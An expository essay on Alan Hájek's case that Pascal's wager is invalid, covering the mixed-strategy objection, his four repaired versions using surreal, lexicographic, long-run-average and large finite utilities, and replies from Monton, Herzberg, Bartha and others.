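# Alan Hájek on why repaired versions of Pascal's wager fail

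## Pascal's wager and why Hájek calls it invalid

Pascal's wager is an argument that a rational person should take steps to believe in God, whether or not the evidence favours God's existence. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious thinker, set it out in unfinished notes published after his death as the *Pensées*. He held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, so he argued from what a person stands to gain or lose, unlike Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes, who had tried to prove God's existence. *Pascal's Wager*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the philosopher Alan Hájek, quotes Ian Hacking's description of the wager as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

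Most critics dispute one of Pascal's assumptions. A convinced atheist may give God's existence zero probability. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Others doubt that any reward could have infinite value. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) instead grants Pascal every assumption and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. Hájek then built four versions of the wager in which it does follow, but rejected them all on theological grounds, because in each one something could be better than salvation, which Pascal thought the best thing possible.

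### The three premises

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to represent how much an agent values an outcome. To find an act's expected utility, they multiply the utility of its outcome in each possible state of the world by that state's probability, then add the results. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If each dollar counts for one unit of utility, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining it has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should take the bet.

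Hájek's reconstruction of the wager runs as follows.

1. Rationality requires an agent to give God's existence a positive probability, p.
2. The utilities of the possible outcomes are those in the matrix below, where f1, f2 and f3 are finite numbers.
3. Rationality requires an agent to perform the act of maximum expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
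| Wager for God | ∞ | f2 |
| Wager against God | f1 | f3 |

Pascal concludes that rationality requires the agent to wager for God. He knew that people cannot believe at will, so "wagering for God" means resolving to live in a way that fosters belief in God, and doing so until death. Pascal allows no abstention, so anyone who does not embark on such a life wagers against God.

Take a doubter who gives God's existence a probability of 0.01. If there is no God, she would much rather have lived without religious duties, so she sets f3 at 10 and f2 at 1. Wagering against a God who does exist she rates at 5, which is f1. Her expected utilities are then:

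- wagering against God: (0.01 × 5) + (0.99 × 10) = 9.95
- wagering for God: (0.01 × ∞) + (0.99 × 1) = ∞

The second line follows because multiplying ∞ by any positive number gives ∞, and so does adding any finite number to it. The result would have been the same if the doubter had put p at one in a billion. Pascal therefore doesn't need to know how sceptical his reader is, as long as the reader gives God's existence a probability above zero.

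### A coin toss does just as well

Suppose the doubter tosses a fair coin and plans to wager for God on heads and against God on tails. This is a mixed strategy, a plan that leaves the choice between two acts to chance. Its expected utility is (½ × ∞) + (½ × 9.95) = ∞, the same as that of wagering for God outright. She could instead wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if her lottery ticket wins, and the expected utility would still be infinite, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinity. In general, if an act has probability q of ending in wagering for God, its expected utility is (q × ∞) + ((1 − q) × 9.95), which is infinite for every q above zero. Premise 3 requires her to choose the act with the highest expected utility, but infinitely many acts tie for highest. Hájek and Jackson point out that wagering against God outright is still worse than any of these, with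 an expected utility of only 9.95.

Hájek credits two predecessors. Richard Jeffrey, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), compared an act that gives a 0.99 chance of heaven with one that gives a 0.01 chance. An agent would and should strongly prefer the first, he wrote, yet the calculation gives both acts the same expected utility. In a short 1986 article, Antony Duff extended the point to every course of action. He argued that each has infinite expected utility because none can make it certain that a person will never come to believe in God.

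Hájek develops Duff's claim. Someone who goes for a beer instead of thinking about the wager may still end up wagering for God. So may a devil worshipper who works hard to avoid it, because the effort might fail. If our doubter thinks there is one chance in a billion that an evening at the pub will lead to a religious life, the pub has infinite expected utility for her. But then so does every other action, and decision theory can no longer guide her choices. Hájek treats this as a reductio ad absurdum of using ∞ as a utility in decision theory.

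Duff had written as if the probability of coming to believe were the same for everyone. Hájek adds that these probabilities belong to a particular agent, and an agent who feels certain that she will never wager for God has q = 0. He covers her case with regularity, the condition that a rational agent gives probability 0 only to contradictions and probability 1 only to logical truths. Its defenders regard anything else as dogmatism, since the usual rules for revising beliefs never move a probability away from 0, whatever the evidence. Wagering for God some day is not a contradiction, so a regular agent must give it a positive probability whatever she is doing now. Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2021) also concludes that any act counts as a mixed strategy, given regularity. Pascal could hardly object to regularity, because he gives no argument for premise 1 and regularity supplies one.

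Regularity has critics, however. Hájek and Jackson observe that a radium atom might decay at exactly noon, even though the standard theory gives this a probability of 0. Hájek's argument doesn't depend on regularity, and he calls the appeal to it "overkill". His claim about the pub holds for any agent who in fact gives some positive probability to ending up wagering for God, for whatever reason. The coin toss alone is enough to establish the charge of invalidity.

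### Invalidity or a false premise?

A critic might reply that the fault Hájek has found is in premise 2, not in the inference, because the matrix lists two acts when there are many more. Hájek answers in a note that decision theorists normally list only the pure acts. The entries for those acts already fix the expected utility of every mixture of them, and nobody could list all the mixtures as further rows, because there are uncountably many. On this view, anyone who accepts Pascal's matrix has also accepted the coin toss as an option. Hájek does not think it matters much whether we call the argument invalid or say it has a false premise, since it is unsound either way.

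The defence works better for the coin than for the beer. Someone who tosses the coin is choosing at random between the two acts in the matrix. The beer drinker, by Pascal's definition, has wagered against God today, though she may take up a religious life next year. Hájek presumes that Pascal would let a late convert receive the infinite reward. If so, the finite f1 understates what wagering against God today might bring, which is an objection to premise 2. Hájek can avoid this difficulty by reading the two rows as settled ways of life and treating everything a person does today as a gamble between them. But then nobody wagers for God outright either, since today's resolve may lapse. The coin toss raises none of these problems, so it is the safest basis for the charge of invalidity.

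If the coin lands tails, the doubter must wager against God, which is worth 9.95 to her, and she would have done better with heads. Hájek gives two reasons why Pascal's argument does not then apply again and require her to act as if the coin had landed heads. First, a good strategy need not have the best results. Fire insurance, for example, is sensible even for a house that never burns down. Second, and more importantly, by Pascal's own reckoning she still has infinite expected utility whatever she does next. This second reason depends on the stronger claim about all acts, and that dependence matters for Bradley Monton's reply below.

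### Schlesinger's rule

The obvious repair is to break the tie. George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when several acts have infinite expected utility, an agent should choose the one that makes the prize most probable. On this rule, the doubter should wager for God outright, which gives a 0.01 chance of salvation, compared with 0.005 for the coin toss and roughly 0.0017 for the die. Askell (2012), in *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, answers the objection in much the same way, arguing that rolling a die or drinking a beer is less likely to lead to heaven than some other act. The rule is strongly intuitive, since it would be very odd not to care whether one had a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of an infinite good.

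Hájek grants that Schlesinger's rule is plausible and that Pascal might have done well to adopt it. But Pascal did not adopt it, and an argument that needs an extra premise is invalid without that premise. Some similar arguments are valid, including four of Hájek's own. The rule also needs support. Roy Sorensen called it ad hoc, according to *Notes to Pascal's Wager* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Paul Bartha has since given it a systematic basis.

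Stochastic dominance is a weaker and more familiar principle than Schlesinger's rule, but it doesn't always support the rule's rankings. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares a 0.01 chance of an infinite payoff with a 0.1 chance of one, where both options give 10 otherwise. The 0.1 chance dominates, and Tarsney offers this as a simple reply to Hájek. The reply works because both options have the same finite payoff, whereas our doubter gives up some finite utility by living religiously. Wagering for God gives her a 0.01 chance of a utility of 10 or more, and the coin toss gives her a 0.5 chance, mostly from the case where there is no God, the coin lands tails and she enjoys herself. Neither option dominates, then, if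 we set aside any other uncertainty in her life. Schlesinger's rule ranks them only because it ignores finite differences.

Hájek and Jackson also object that maximising the probability of wagering for God requires different options from those in Pascal's matrix. The agent must be choosing among acts that may or may not lead her to wager for God, such as trying or intending to do so.

### Facing the wager again

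Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends the original argument without a tie-breaking rule. Suppose the doubter decides to wager for God if a six-sided die lands on 1, and it lands on 4. Her plan had infinite expected utility before the roll but no longer does, so she is again an unbeliever facing Pascal's wager. Monton argues that if rolling was rational the first time, it is rational now, and again after each further failure. The chance of failing k times in a row is (5/6)^k, which is about 1 per cent after 25 rolls and approaches zero as the number of rolls grows. With probability 1 she will succeed after finitely many rolls, though a die with more sides would take longer on average. Monton concludes that she should skip the rolling and wager for God at once, since she can foresee that the process will end there.

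Monton objects to Hájek's note on the losing toss, arguing that a mixed strategy loses its value when the chance event goes the wrong way, just as a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it has lost. This is correct about the strategy, but Hájek's remark concerned what the agent does next. If only wagering for God and deliberate gambles on it have infinite expected utility, then an agent who loses a roll must indeed roll again or wager for God. But if going for a beer also has infinite expected utility, she may do that instead.

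Monton concedes that nothing in the paper gives agents an incentive to try to believe if they have some chance of coming to believe without trying. His reply is meant for people whose belief is a matter of will. He leaves even them a way out, because they can decide now to remain unbelievers for fifty years and then believe. As long as they have some chance of living that long, the plan has infinite expected utility, and no losing roll occurs in the meantime to change it.

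Robertson replied in 2012 that the repeated gamble can fail on its own terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the construction, the agent rolls a 4-sided die first, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided one, with (n + 1)² sides on the nth roll. Every roll has some chance of success, so every roll has infinite expected utility, and the agent is doing what Monton asks of her. The chance that she never succeeds is

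(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × …

After n rolls this product equals (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)), which falls from 3/4 to 2/3 to 5/8 and approaches 1/2. So if she kept rolling for ever, she would have a 1/2 chance of never wagering for God. Monton's argument for giving in early depended on success being certain in the long run, which it isn't with these dice.

Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied in the same year that, because time is continuous, the agent could in principle get through Robertson's entire infinite sequence within a minute, making the first roll after half a minute, the next after another quarter of a minute, and so on. If she has lost every roll, she is still an unbeliever when the minute is up, and by Monton's reasoning she should roll again. Easwaran and Monton proved that if she gambles at uncountably many times, with some chance of success each time, then with probability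 1 she wagers for God at one of them. They assume, as is usual, that she cannot later undo the wager.

Shrinking the chances no longer helps, which is easy to show when the rolls are independent. We can group the rolls into those with at least a 1/2 chance of success, those with at least a 1/3 chance, and so on. Every roll belongs to one of these groups. Since there are uncountably many rolls but only countably many groups, at least one group must contain infinitely many rolls. Infinitely many independent rolls, each with at least the same fixed chance of success, produce a success with probability 1.

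Easwaran and Monton admit that nobody could physically roll a die uncountably many times, but they hold that a person should act as an idealised version of herself would eventually act, and so should wager for God outright. This step, not the theorem, looks doubtful. An actual agent with Robertson's dice can make only finitely many rolls, and at every point there is a better than even chance that she has not yet succeeded. It is unclear why she should copy someone who can do what she cannot. The principle that she should may be defensible, but Pascal's three premises include neither it nor Schlesinger's rule.

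### The agent who is still deliberating

In a 2024 article, "Reflections on Infinite Utility and Deliberation in Pascal's Wager", Hájek made his case without the coin and the dice. In Hájek and Jackson's summary of the argument, a doubter who has not made up her mind thinks it 30 per cent likely that she will decide to wager for God. Her expected utility while she deliberates is (0.3 × ∞) + (0.7 × 9.95) = ∞. Deciding for God would not raise it, so she may as well go on deliberating.

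One reply draws on work elsewhere in decision theory. Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi, and Yang Liu with Huw Price have all argued that a person who is deliberating cannot rationally assign probabilities to what she will decide. If they are right, the doubter cannot rationally assign her 30 per cent probability, and her expected utility is undefined while she deliberates.

Hájek rejects the thesis and argues that, even if true, it would not save the wager. Premise 3 recommends wagering for God only if that act has greater expected utility than every other act available to the agent. An infinite quantity is not greater than an undefined one, because there is no second value to compare it with.

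Pascal would presumably say that she has no right to wait, since anyone who has not begun the religious life has already wagered against God. He may be right about which row of the matrix she is in today, but she could still leave it later, and the finite value of 9.95 is based on the assumption that she stays.

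## Four valid versions of the wager

The coin toss defeats Pascal's argument because half of ∞ is still ∞. To repair the argument, Hájek looked for a way of valuing salvation that meets two requirements. Overriding Utility requires salvation to outweigh all the other utilities in the matrix, whatever positive probability the agent gives to God's existence. Without this requirement, Hájek says, we would have a different argument from Pascal's. Distinguishable Expectations requires an act's expected utility to fall as its chance of ending in wagering for God falls, so that a rational agent has to make that chance as high as possible.

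Pascal's reward of ∞ satisfies Overriding Utility but not Distinguishable Expectations. A modest finite reward satisfies neither. If our doubter valued salvation at 100, wagering for God would be worth only (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 1) = 1.99 to her and wagering against God would be worth 9.95, so she would gain by making a religious life less likely.

The two requirements are closely connected. A gamble between wagering for God and wagering against is worth the average of the two acts' values, weighted by their chances. In ordinary arithmetic, that average rises with the chance of wagering for God whenever wagering for God is the better act. So if salvation has a value that follows ordinary arithmetic and is large enough to make wagering for God the better act, wagering for God is also better than tossing a coin to decide.

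Hájek found four such repairs. Apart from his theological objection to all four, each has a weak point of its own.

### Salvation worth ω

The first repair replaces ∞ with an infinite number that shrinks when we halve it. Hájek chose one from the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Conway built each number from two sets of numbers already constructed, a left set and a right set, with every number in the left set smaller than every number in the right. The new number lies between the two sets. The first number is 0, and both its sets are empty because no numbers exist yet. Putting 0 in the left set and nothing in the right gives 1, and the reverse gives −1. The next stage gives 2, which has 0 and 1 in its left set, and ½, which lies between 0 and 1.

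After infinitely many stages, Conway could put all of 0, 1, 2, 3, … in the left set and nothing in the right. The result is ω, which is larger than every whole number. The same stage produces 1/ω, with 0 on its left and 1, ½, ¼, … on its right. It is an infinitesimal, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. Later stages add ω − 1, ω + 1, ω/2, √ω and ω². Hájek preferred this system to Georg Cantor's older theory of infinite numbers because Cantor's has numbers larger than ω but no ω/2, the kind of value needed to represent a half chance of salvation.

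For our doubter, the matrix and the expected utilities are now as follows. Each entry for the coin is the average of the entries for the two acts the toss could lead to.

| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ω | 1 | ω/100 + 0.99 |
| Toss a coin | ω/2 + 2.5 | 5.5 | ω/200 + 5.47 |
| Wager against God | 5 | 10 | 9.95 |

Wagering for God is now the best act, even without a tie-breaking rule. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, showed that the difference in expected utility between this act and a gamble like the coin toss is infinite, whatever the finite utilities are. Here it is ω/200 − 4.48. Herzberg also thought that Hájek's proof tacitly assumed that religious people have the better life if there is no God. But the proof requires only that wagering for God has the higher expected utility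 overall. The ranking holds even though our doubter would much prefer the irreligious life in a godless world.

An evening at the pub with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a religious life still has infinite expected utility, roughly ω/100,000,000,000 + 9.95. Hájek thinks a defender of the wager could accept this, because the pub now ranks far below wagering for God.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

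This version runs into trouble if the doubter's probability for God's existence is infinitesimal. Suppose that p = 1/ω. Then:

- wagering for God: (1/ω × ω) + (1 − 1/ω) × 1 = 2 − 1/ω, or about 2
- wagering against God: (1/ω × 5) + (1 − 1/ω) × 10 = 10 − 5/ω, or about 10

She should now wager against God. Larger infinitesimals can reverse this verdict. If p = 1/√ω, which is infinitely larger than 1/ω, the first product is √ω and wagering for God is infinitely better. Even p = 10/ω is enough, since wagering for God is then worth about 11. A defender could raise the value of salvation to ω², but a sceptic with p = 1/ω² should still wager against God. No surreal utility is large enough for every positive surreal probability, so this repair meets Overriding Utility only if we exclude infinitesimals.

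Graham Oppy had already argued, in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, that we cannot simply exclude infinitesimal probabilities. He criticised Nicholas Rescher for treating every probability as either zero or finite. Oppy observed that, for each whole number n, there could be a god who rewards all and only people who live for exactly n years. Pascal holds that reason can decide nothing about such matters, so he has no grounds for thinking one of these gods likelier than another, or less likely than his own. Infinitely many gods cannot all have the same positive real probability, because the total would exceed 1. Oppy concluded that a consistent sceptic should give each god at most an infinitesimal probability.

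The sceptic could instead give the gods probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. Oppy acknowledges this in a later chapter, *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, and doubts that a fair lottery with a countable infinity of tickets is coherent. He appeals instead to uncountably many possible gods, which cannot all have positive real probabilities, even unequal ones. He also argues that anyone who accepts infinite utilities has no good reason to refuse infinitesimal probabilities. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, would give probability 0 to invented gods supported only by bare logical possibility. That reply removes the many rival gods but gives up regularity, the condition that only contradictions get probability 0.

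The rival gods create a further difficulty for anyone who uses Oppy's argument to escape this version of the wager. They offer rewards too, so the agent can no longer put a single finite number in the column for a world without Pascal's God. The comparison of about 2 with about 10 holds only for an agent whose p is infinitesimal and who has no other gods to consider.

Hájek thinks that Pascal foresaw the problem, because Pascal limits his conclusion to cases where there is not an infinity of chances of losing for each chance of winning. But this limit makes the first premise harder to defend, because rationality must now forbid infinitesimal probabilities for God's existence as well as zero, and regularity forbids only zero. Sylvia Wenmackers finds Pascal's reasons for the exclusion unclear, and argues that a decision theory with infinite utilities should also be able to combine them with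 infinitesimal probabilities. Hájek doubts that anyone has an infinitesimal degree of belief in God. If he is right, the surreal wager still applies to everyone in Pascal's actual audience except those who put the probability at zero.

### Why maximise a surreal quantity?

Bartha raises a different objection, to the third premise. Decision theorists usually justify maximising expected utility by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, then we can assign real numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One axiom is continuity. Suppose she prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good to her as the dollar. A follower of Pascal violates this axiom, since she prefers any real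 chance of salvation to the dollar. Edward McClennen concluded that the third premise loses its support once we allow infinite utilities. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, adds that we can interpret real utilities through preferences among gambles, but have no equally straightforward interpretation of surreal ones.

Herzberg answered McClennen for the hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal members, which Howard Sobel had suggested using for the wager. Replacing ω with an infinite hyperreal gives the same ranking of the three acts and the same weakness when p is infinitesimal. Herzberg proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which the probabilities may be hyperreal and a weaker axiom replaces continuity. This axiom requires some chance of salvation, possibly an infinitesimal one, to be worse than the dollar. In 2011 Herzberg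 could not see how to prove a similar theorem for the surreals.

Chen and Rubio have since proved a representation theorem that gives surreal expected utility the kind of foundation Bartha found missing, and their theory ranks wagering for God above every mixed strategy. But a theorem of this kind applies only to agents whose preferences already satisfy its axioms. It gives someone who doesn't value salvation infinitely more than earthly goods no reason to do so.

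The theorem also doesn't remove the problem of infinitesimal probabilities. If salvation is worth ω, a 1/ω chance of salvation is exactly as good as one unit of utility, so an agent needs preferences about infinitesimal chances for her surreal utilities to have their usual meaning. As Herzberg points out in the hyperreal case, she can have such preferences without giving God's existence an infinitesimal probability. But it is harder to maintain that giving it one would be irrational. Hájek and Jackson report that Chen and Rubio give up Pascal's claim that everyone with a positive probability for God's existence should wager.

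### Earthly and heavenly value

Hájek's second repair avoids infinite numbers by dividing value into two kinds, earthly and heavenly. Salvation has one unit of heavenly value, and every other outcome has none. An agent first compares the heavenly expectations of her acts, and considers earthly expectations only if the heavenly ones are equal. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

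Each pair in the matrix gives the earthly value first and the heavenly value second. We can assume that a religious life has an earthly value of 1 for the doubter whether or not God exists.

| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) |
| Toss a coin | (3, 0.5) | (5.5, 0) | (5.475, 0.005) |
| Wager against God | (5, 0) | (10, 0) | (9.95, 0) |

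The heavenly expectations of 0.01, 0.005 and 0 settle the matter, and the earthly advantage of wagering against God never comes into play.

Infinitesimal probabilities do not undermine the lexicographic version. In the surreal version, salvation is worth ω units of earthly goods, so a 1/ω chance of it is worth one unit, and many earthly goods are worth more. The lexicographic version has no exchange rate between salvation and earthly goods. If p = 1/ω, the heavenly expectations are 1/ω, 1/(2ω) and 0, in the same order as before. Hájek adds that Pascal could even rank an infinitesimal chance of salvation above a guaranteed turn at the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game whose expected payoff is infinite. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* objects that in all such versions, including vector-valued ones, the result depends on the exact probabilities and utilities chosen. That is true of the surreal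 version but not of the lexicographic one.

The drawback is that earthly value hardly ever counts, because two acts seldom have exactly the same chance of leading to a religious life. If our doubter thinks that walking to work instead of taking the bus would raise her chance by one in a trillion, she must walk, however bad the weather. The surreal version also requires this for an increase of one in a trillion, and the lexicographic version requires it even for infinitesimal increases.

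Bartha's objection about interpretation applies to this repair too. Here even a tiny chance of salvation is never worse than a dollar, so the preferences violate even Herzberg's weakened form of continuity. But they have their own mathematical foundation. Hájek notes that Melvin Hausner and Robert Thrall proved in 1954 that lexicographic utility functions exist.

### Finite happiness that never ends

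Pascal promised "an infinity of infinitely happy life", but Hájek's third repair supposes that heaven is only finitely pleasant at any moment and lasts for ever. The total utility is still infinite, so we need another way to compare endless goods. Hájek imagines a cup of coffee and a glass of cognac that never run out, where the coffee gives 1 unit of utility per unit of time and the cognac gives 2. A principle of Peter Vallentyne's ranks the cognac higher because its running total is always larger. But we can't calculate an expected utility from this ranking alone, because we also need to know how much better the cognac is.

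Economists have a measure for comparing endless streams of utility, the long-run average. We add up the utility received by time t, divide by t, and see what value the result approaches as t grows. The coffee scores 1 and the cognac 2. An endless schnapps that gives 2.1 units scores 2.1, so it is only slightly better than the cognac.

Suppose that heaven gives 1 unit a year forever, and that anyone who misses it gets nothing after death. Someone who enjoys 80 years on earth at 10 units a year and then dies unsaved has a lifetime total of 800. The yearly average falls to 1 after 800 years and to 0.01 after 80,000. It approaches 0 because the total stops growing at death while the number of years keeps growing, and the same is true of any finite life. Only the outcome that leads to heaven has a long-run average of 1, so the matrix contains a single 1 and its other entries are 0.

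| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the heavenly values from the previous matrix. Infinitesimal probabilities are harmless for a similar reason, since wagering against God has an expected average of exactly 0, which any positive p exceeds.

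Unlike the lexicographic version, this one doesn't use earthly value to break ties. Someone certain that there is no God would have to rate 80 happy years and one miserable afternoon equally, since both average 0. Delay doesn't affect the measure either, so a heaven that began after a thousand years of torture would still score 1.

The repair also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future as much as the present, or nearly so. If she discounts each year by 5 per cent relative to the one before, an eternity at 1 unit a year is worth only 20 units to her now. The repair further assumes that time passes in heaven. Jordan points out that a wager based on endless moments of happiness is incompatible with a timeless afterlife, whereas a finite wager doesn't depend on whether the afterlife is timeless.

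### A large finite reward

The fourth repair gives salvation an ordinary finite utility, f. Pascal fixed the utilities and asked who should wager, whereas Hájek fixes the audience and asks how large f must be for all of them to wager. His audience is everyone, past, present or future, who gives God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability. Hájek takes their number to be finite, so there is a lowest probability among them. If f is large enough for the most sceptical person to wager, it is large enough for everyone else.

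Wagering for God beats wagering against when

f > f1 + (f3 − f2) × (1 − p)/p.

For our doubter the right-hand side is 5 + (9 × 99) = 896. If the most sceptical person shares her other utilities but has p = 0.000001, f must exceed 5 + (9 × 999,999) = 8,999,996. With f at 1,000 and p at 0.01, the results are:

| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1,000 | 1 | 10.99 |
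| Toss a coin | 502.5 | 5.5 | 10.47 |
| Wager against God | 5 | 10 | 9.95 |

Standard decision theory can handle all of this without new numbers or new axioms. Jordan considers that a strong reason to prefer a finite wager, and doubts that a hyperreal one would have much practical use. He says an argument meant to persuade ordinary people should be one that a grocer could use.

The formula shows that the most sceptical person is not always the hardest to convince. Someone with p = 0.01 who hates religious duties, so that f3 exceeds f2 by 900, will wager for God only if f is above 89,105. Hájek can easily allow for this by calculating a threshold for each person and choosing an f above the highest. A more serious difficulty is that utilities are supposed to reflect what each agent values, and a person does not come to value salvation more because somebody else doubts it more. If our doubter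 values salvation at 1,000 and her probability falls to 0.001, wagering for God is worth 1.999 to her and wagering against is worth 9.995. Hájek has shown that some finite value would be enough for everyone, but he has not shown that anyone places that value on salvation.

Philosophers therefore differ on whom the finite wager can persuade. Jordan thought it could persuade agnostics and some atheists, but not people who put the probability of God's existence well below one half. Hájek replied that Jordan had no basis for drawing a line there without saying how much salvation is worth. According to Hájek and Jackson, Michael Rota argues for wagering on Christianity if one thinks its probability is at least 0.5.

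Hájek and Jackson suggest that the agent need not assign salvation a precise value. People rarely have exact utilities, and she might treat salvation as worth anything from f upwards, with or without ∞ as the upper limit. Hájek and Jackson expect any viable decision theory for imprecise utilities to support the wager. Much depends on how such a theory compares ranges. If the doubter's range starts at 1,000 and has no upper limit, wagering for God is worth 10.99 or more and the coin toss 10.47 or more. Wagering against God is worth only 9.95, so it is clearly worst. But the other two ranges overlap, so the doubter can rank those acts only by comparing them at each possible value of salvation. Wagering for God is better at every finite value. If her range includes ∞, the two acts tie there, and she needs a rule that lets her prefer the act that is better at every other value.

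## Why Hájek rejects all four, and the replies

Hájek rejects all four repaired versions because each gives salvation a value that something else could exceed. He takes Pascal to mean that salvation is the best thing possible for a person. If that reading is right, none of the four matrices describes the reward Pascal promised.

### What Pascal wrote about infinity

Shortly before the wager, Pascal remarks that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", any more than one foot adds to an infinite length. In the wager he tells the reader "si vous gagnez vous gagnez tout" ("if you win, you win everything"). Hájek also cites an earlier note in the *Pensées*, where Pascal writes that nothing would be too dear to him for eternity. Hájek thinks the idea fits Catholic tradition.

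The first remark is about infinity in general and applies to salvation only because Pascal calls the reward infinite. The second is about salvation itself, but it could just mean that the winner takes the whole prize. Together they make a reasonable case for Hájek's reading, since a person who has everything can gain nothing more.

In modern notation, Pascal's first remark is ∞ + 1 = ∞. Hájek calls a utility reflexive under addition if, like ∞, it stays the same when a positive amount is added. The repaired utilities lack this property, since ω + 1 is greater than ω and f + 1 is greater than f. A heaven that is twice as pleasant at every moment, with a long-run average of 2, is better than one with an average of 1.

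The version with earthly and heavenly value is harder to fault. Extra earthly value can raise salvation from (1, 1) to (2, 1), but Hájek treats this gain as negligible, because heavenly value settles almost every comparison and salvation already has the maximum amount. He objects that God could have created a third kind of value that outranks the other two. Salvation would then be worth (1, 1, 0), which is worse than (1, 1, 1) and even worse than (0, 0, 1), a reward with no earthly or heavenly value.

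The better reward may also be enormously better, since ω² exceeds ω by the same factor by which ω exceeds 1, and ω³ exceeds ω² by that factor again. Pascal wrote that "the finite is annihilated in the presence of the infinite". By the same reasoning, Hájek says, a salvation worth ω would be nothing beside a reward worth ω².

### The dilemma

The original argument failed because ∞ is also reflexive under multiplication, so any positive finite probability of infinite utility still has infinite expected utility. Hájek therefore poses a dilemma for every version of the wager.

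- If salvation's utility has both kinds of reflexivity, as ∞ does, the argument is invalid.
- If it has neither kind, as in the four repairs, other rewards could surpass salvation without limit.

Pascal needs a utility that stays the same when we add to it but shrinks when we take a fraction of it. In ordinary arithmetic, no number u can even meet the first condition:

u + 1 = u

1 = 0 (subtracting u from both sides)

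We cannot subtract ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. The surreal numbers do allow the subtraction, so no surreal number equals itself plus one. Pascal should also want 2u = u, because otherwise a reward could be twice as good as salvation. But halving both sides gives u = ½u, which again makes the coin toss as good as wagering for God.

The dilemma does not prove that every version fails, because it does not cover the combination of properties Pascal needs. Hájek says he sees no prospect of finding a utility with that combination, and he ends his paper by betting that any future version will fail.

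Hájek's complaint about the four repairs is also narrower than "fail" may suggest. He objects that their matrices do not fit Pascal's theology. The arguments are valid, and he does not dispute the rule of maximising expected utility. Our doubter may never have thought salvation was the best thing possible. If she values it at ω, the mismatch with Pascal's theology gives her no reason not to wager.

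### Why ω and not ω + 1?

Hájek's second objection, which depends less on loyalty to Pascal, is that the value the repaired wagers give salvation seems arbitrary. He draws on Leibniz, who held that God would have no sufficient reason to create any world but the best. If God had created the seventeenth best world, we could ask why he had not chosen the sixteenth. Hájek similarly asks why salvation should be worth ω and not ω + 1, or have two kinds of value and not three. The question does not arise for ∞, because ∞ + 1 = ∞. Hájek does not treat the objection as decisive, because he allows that God may be able to act arbitrarily.

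Herzberg replies that all utility scales are arbitrary in this way, because we choose their zero point and unit, as we do for temperature. The same preferences may therefore give salvation a value of ω on one scale and 2ω on another. This is true, but Hájek's question is about a fixed scale. Once we have chosen the unit, ω + 1 stands for a reward one unit better than salvation, and we can still ask why God does not give it. Herzberg also suggests that God decides how large the reward is, and that believers can know only that it is infinite. A believer might accept that, but on this account God could still have given more.

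Hájek considers whether human happiness has a saturation point, just as a very rich person gains nothing from another dollar. If that point is f, a reward of f + 1 would be no better for anyone than f. A half chance of f would still be worth less than f, so the coin toss would no longer tie with wagering for God. The same reasoning would apply if the saturation point were ω.

Hájek answers that the problem remains, because God made human beings and could have given them a higher saturation point, or one higher still. Any particular limit seems arbitrary and falls far short of Pascal's promise that the winner gains everything.

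Michael Rota, in a 2017 overview of the debate, replied that salvation might be the best thing possible for humans as they actually are, even if we can conceive of greater goods. This is close to Hájek's own reading of Pascal, that salvation is the best thing possible *for you*. If "you" means someone with ordinary human capacities, a reward at the saturation point meets the description. To rule it out, Hájek needs the stronger claim that no better reward is possible even for creatures with greater capacities, but Pascal does not clearly claim this when he writes "you win everything."

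Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, accept a limit of this kind. They assume that a finite being could live forever but could not experience infinite utility at any one moment. They grant that Pascal might well be dissatisfied with the resulting wager, but consider this more a problem for his theology than for the argument. They want to know whether people have reason to attend to infinite gains and losses after death, and whether Pascal would approve does not affect the answer.

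### Larger numbers and better rewards

Hájek objects that since there are larger numbers, better rewards are possible. Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, doubts that this follows. The number ω + 1 exists, but there may be no state of a person that is worth that much.

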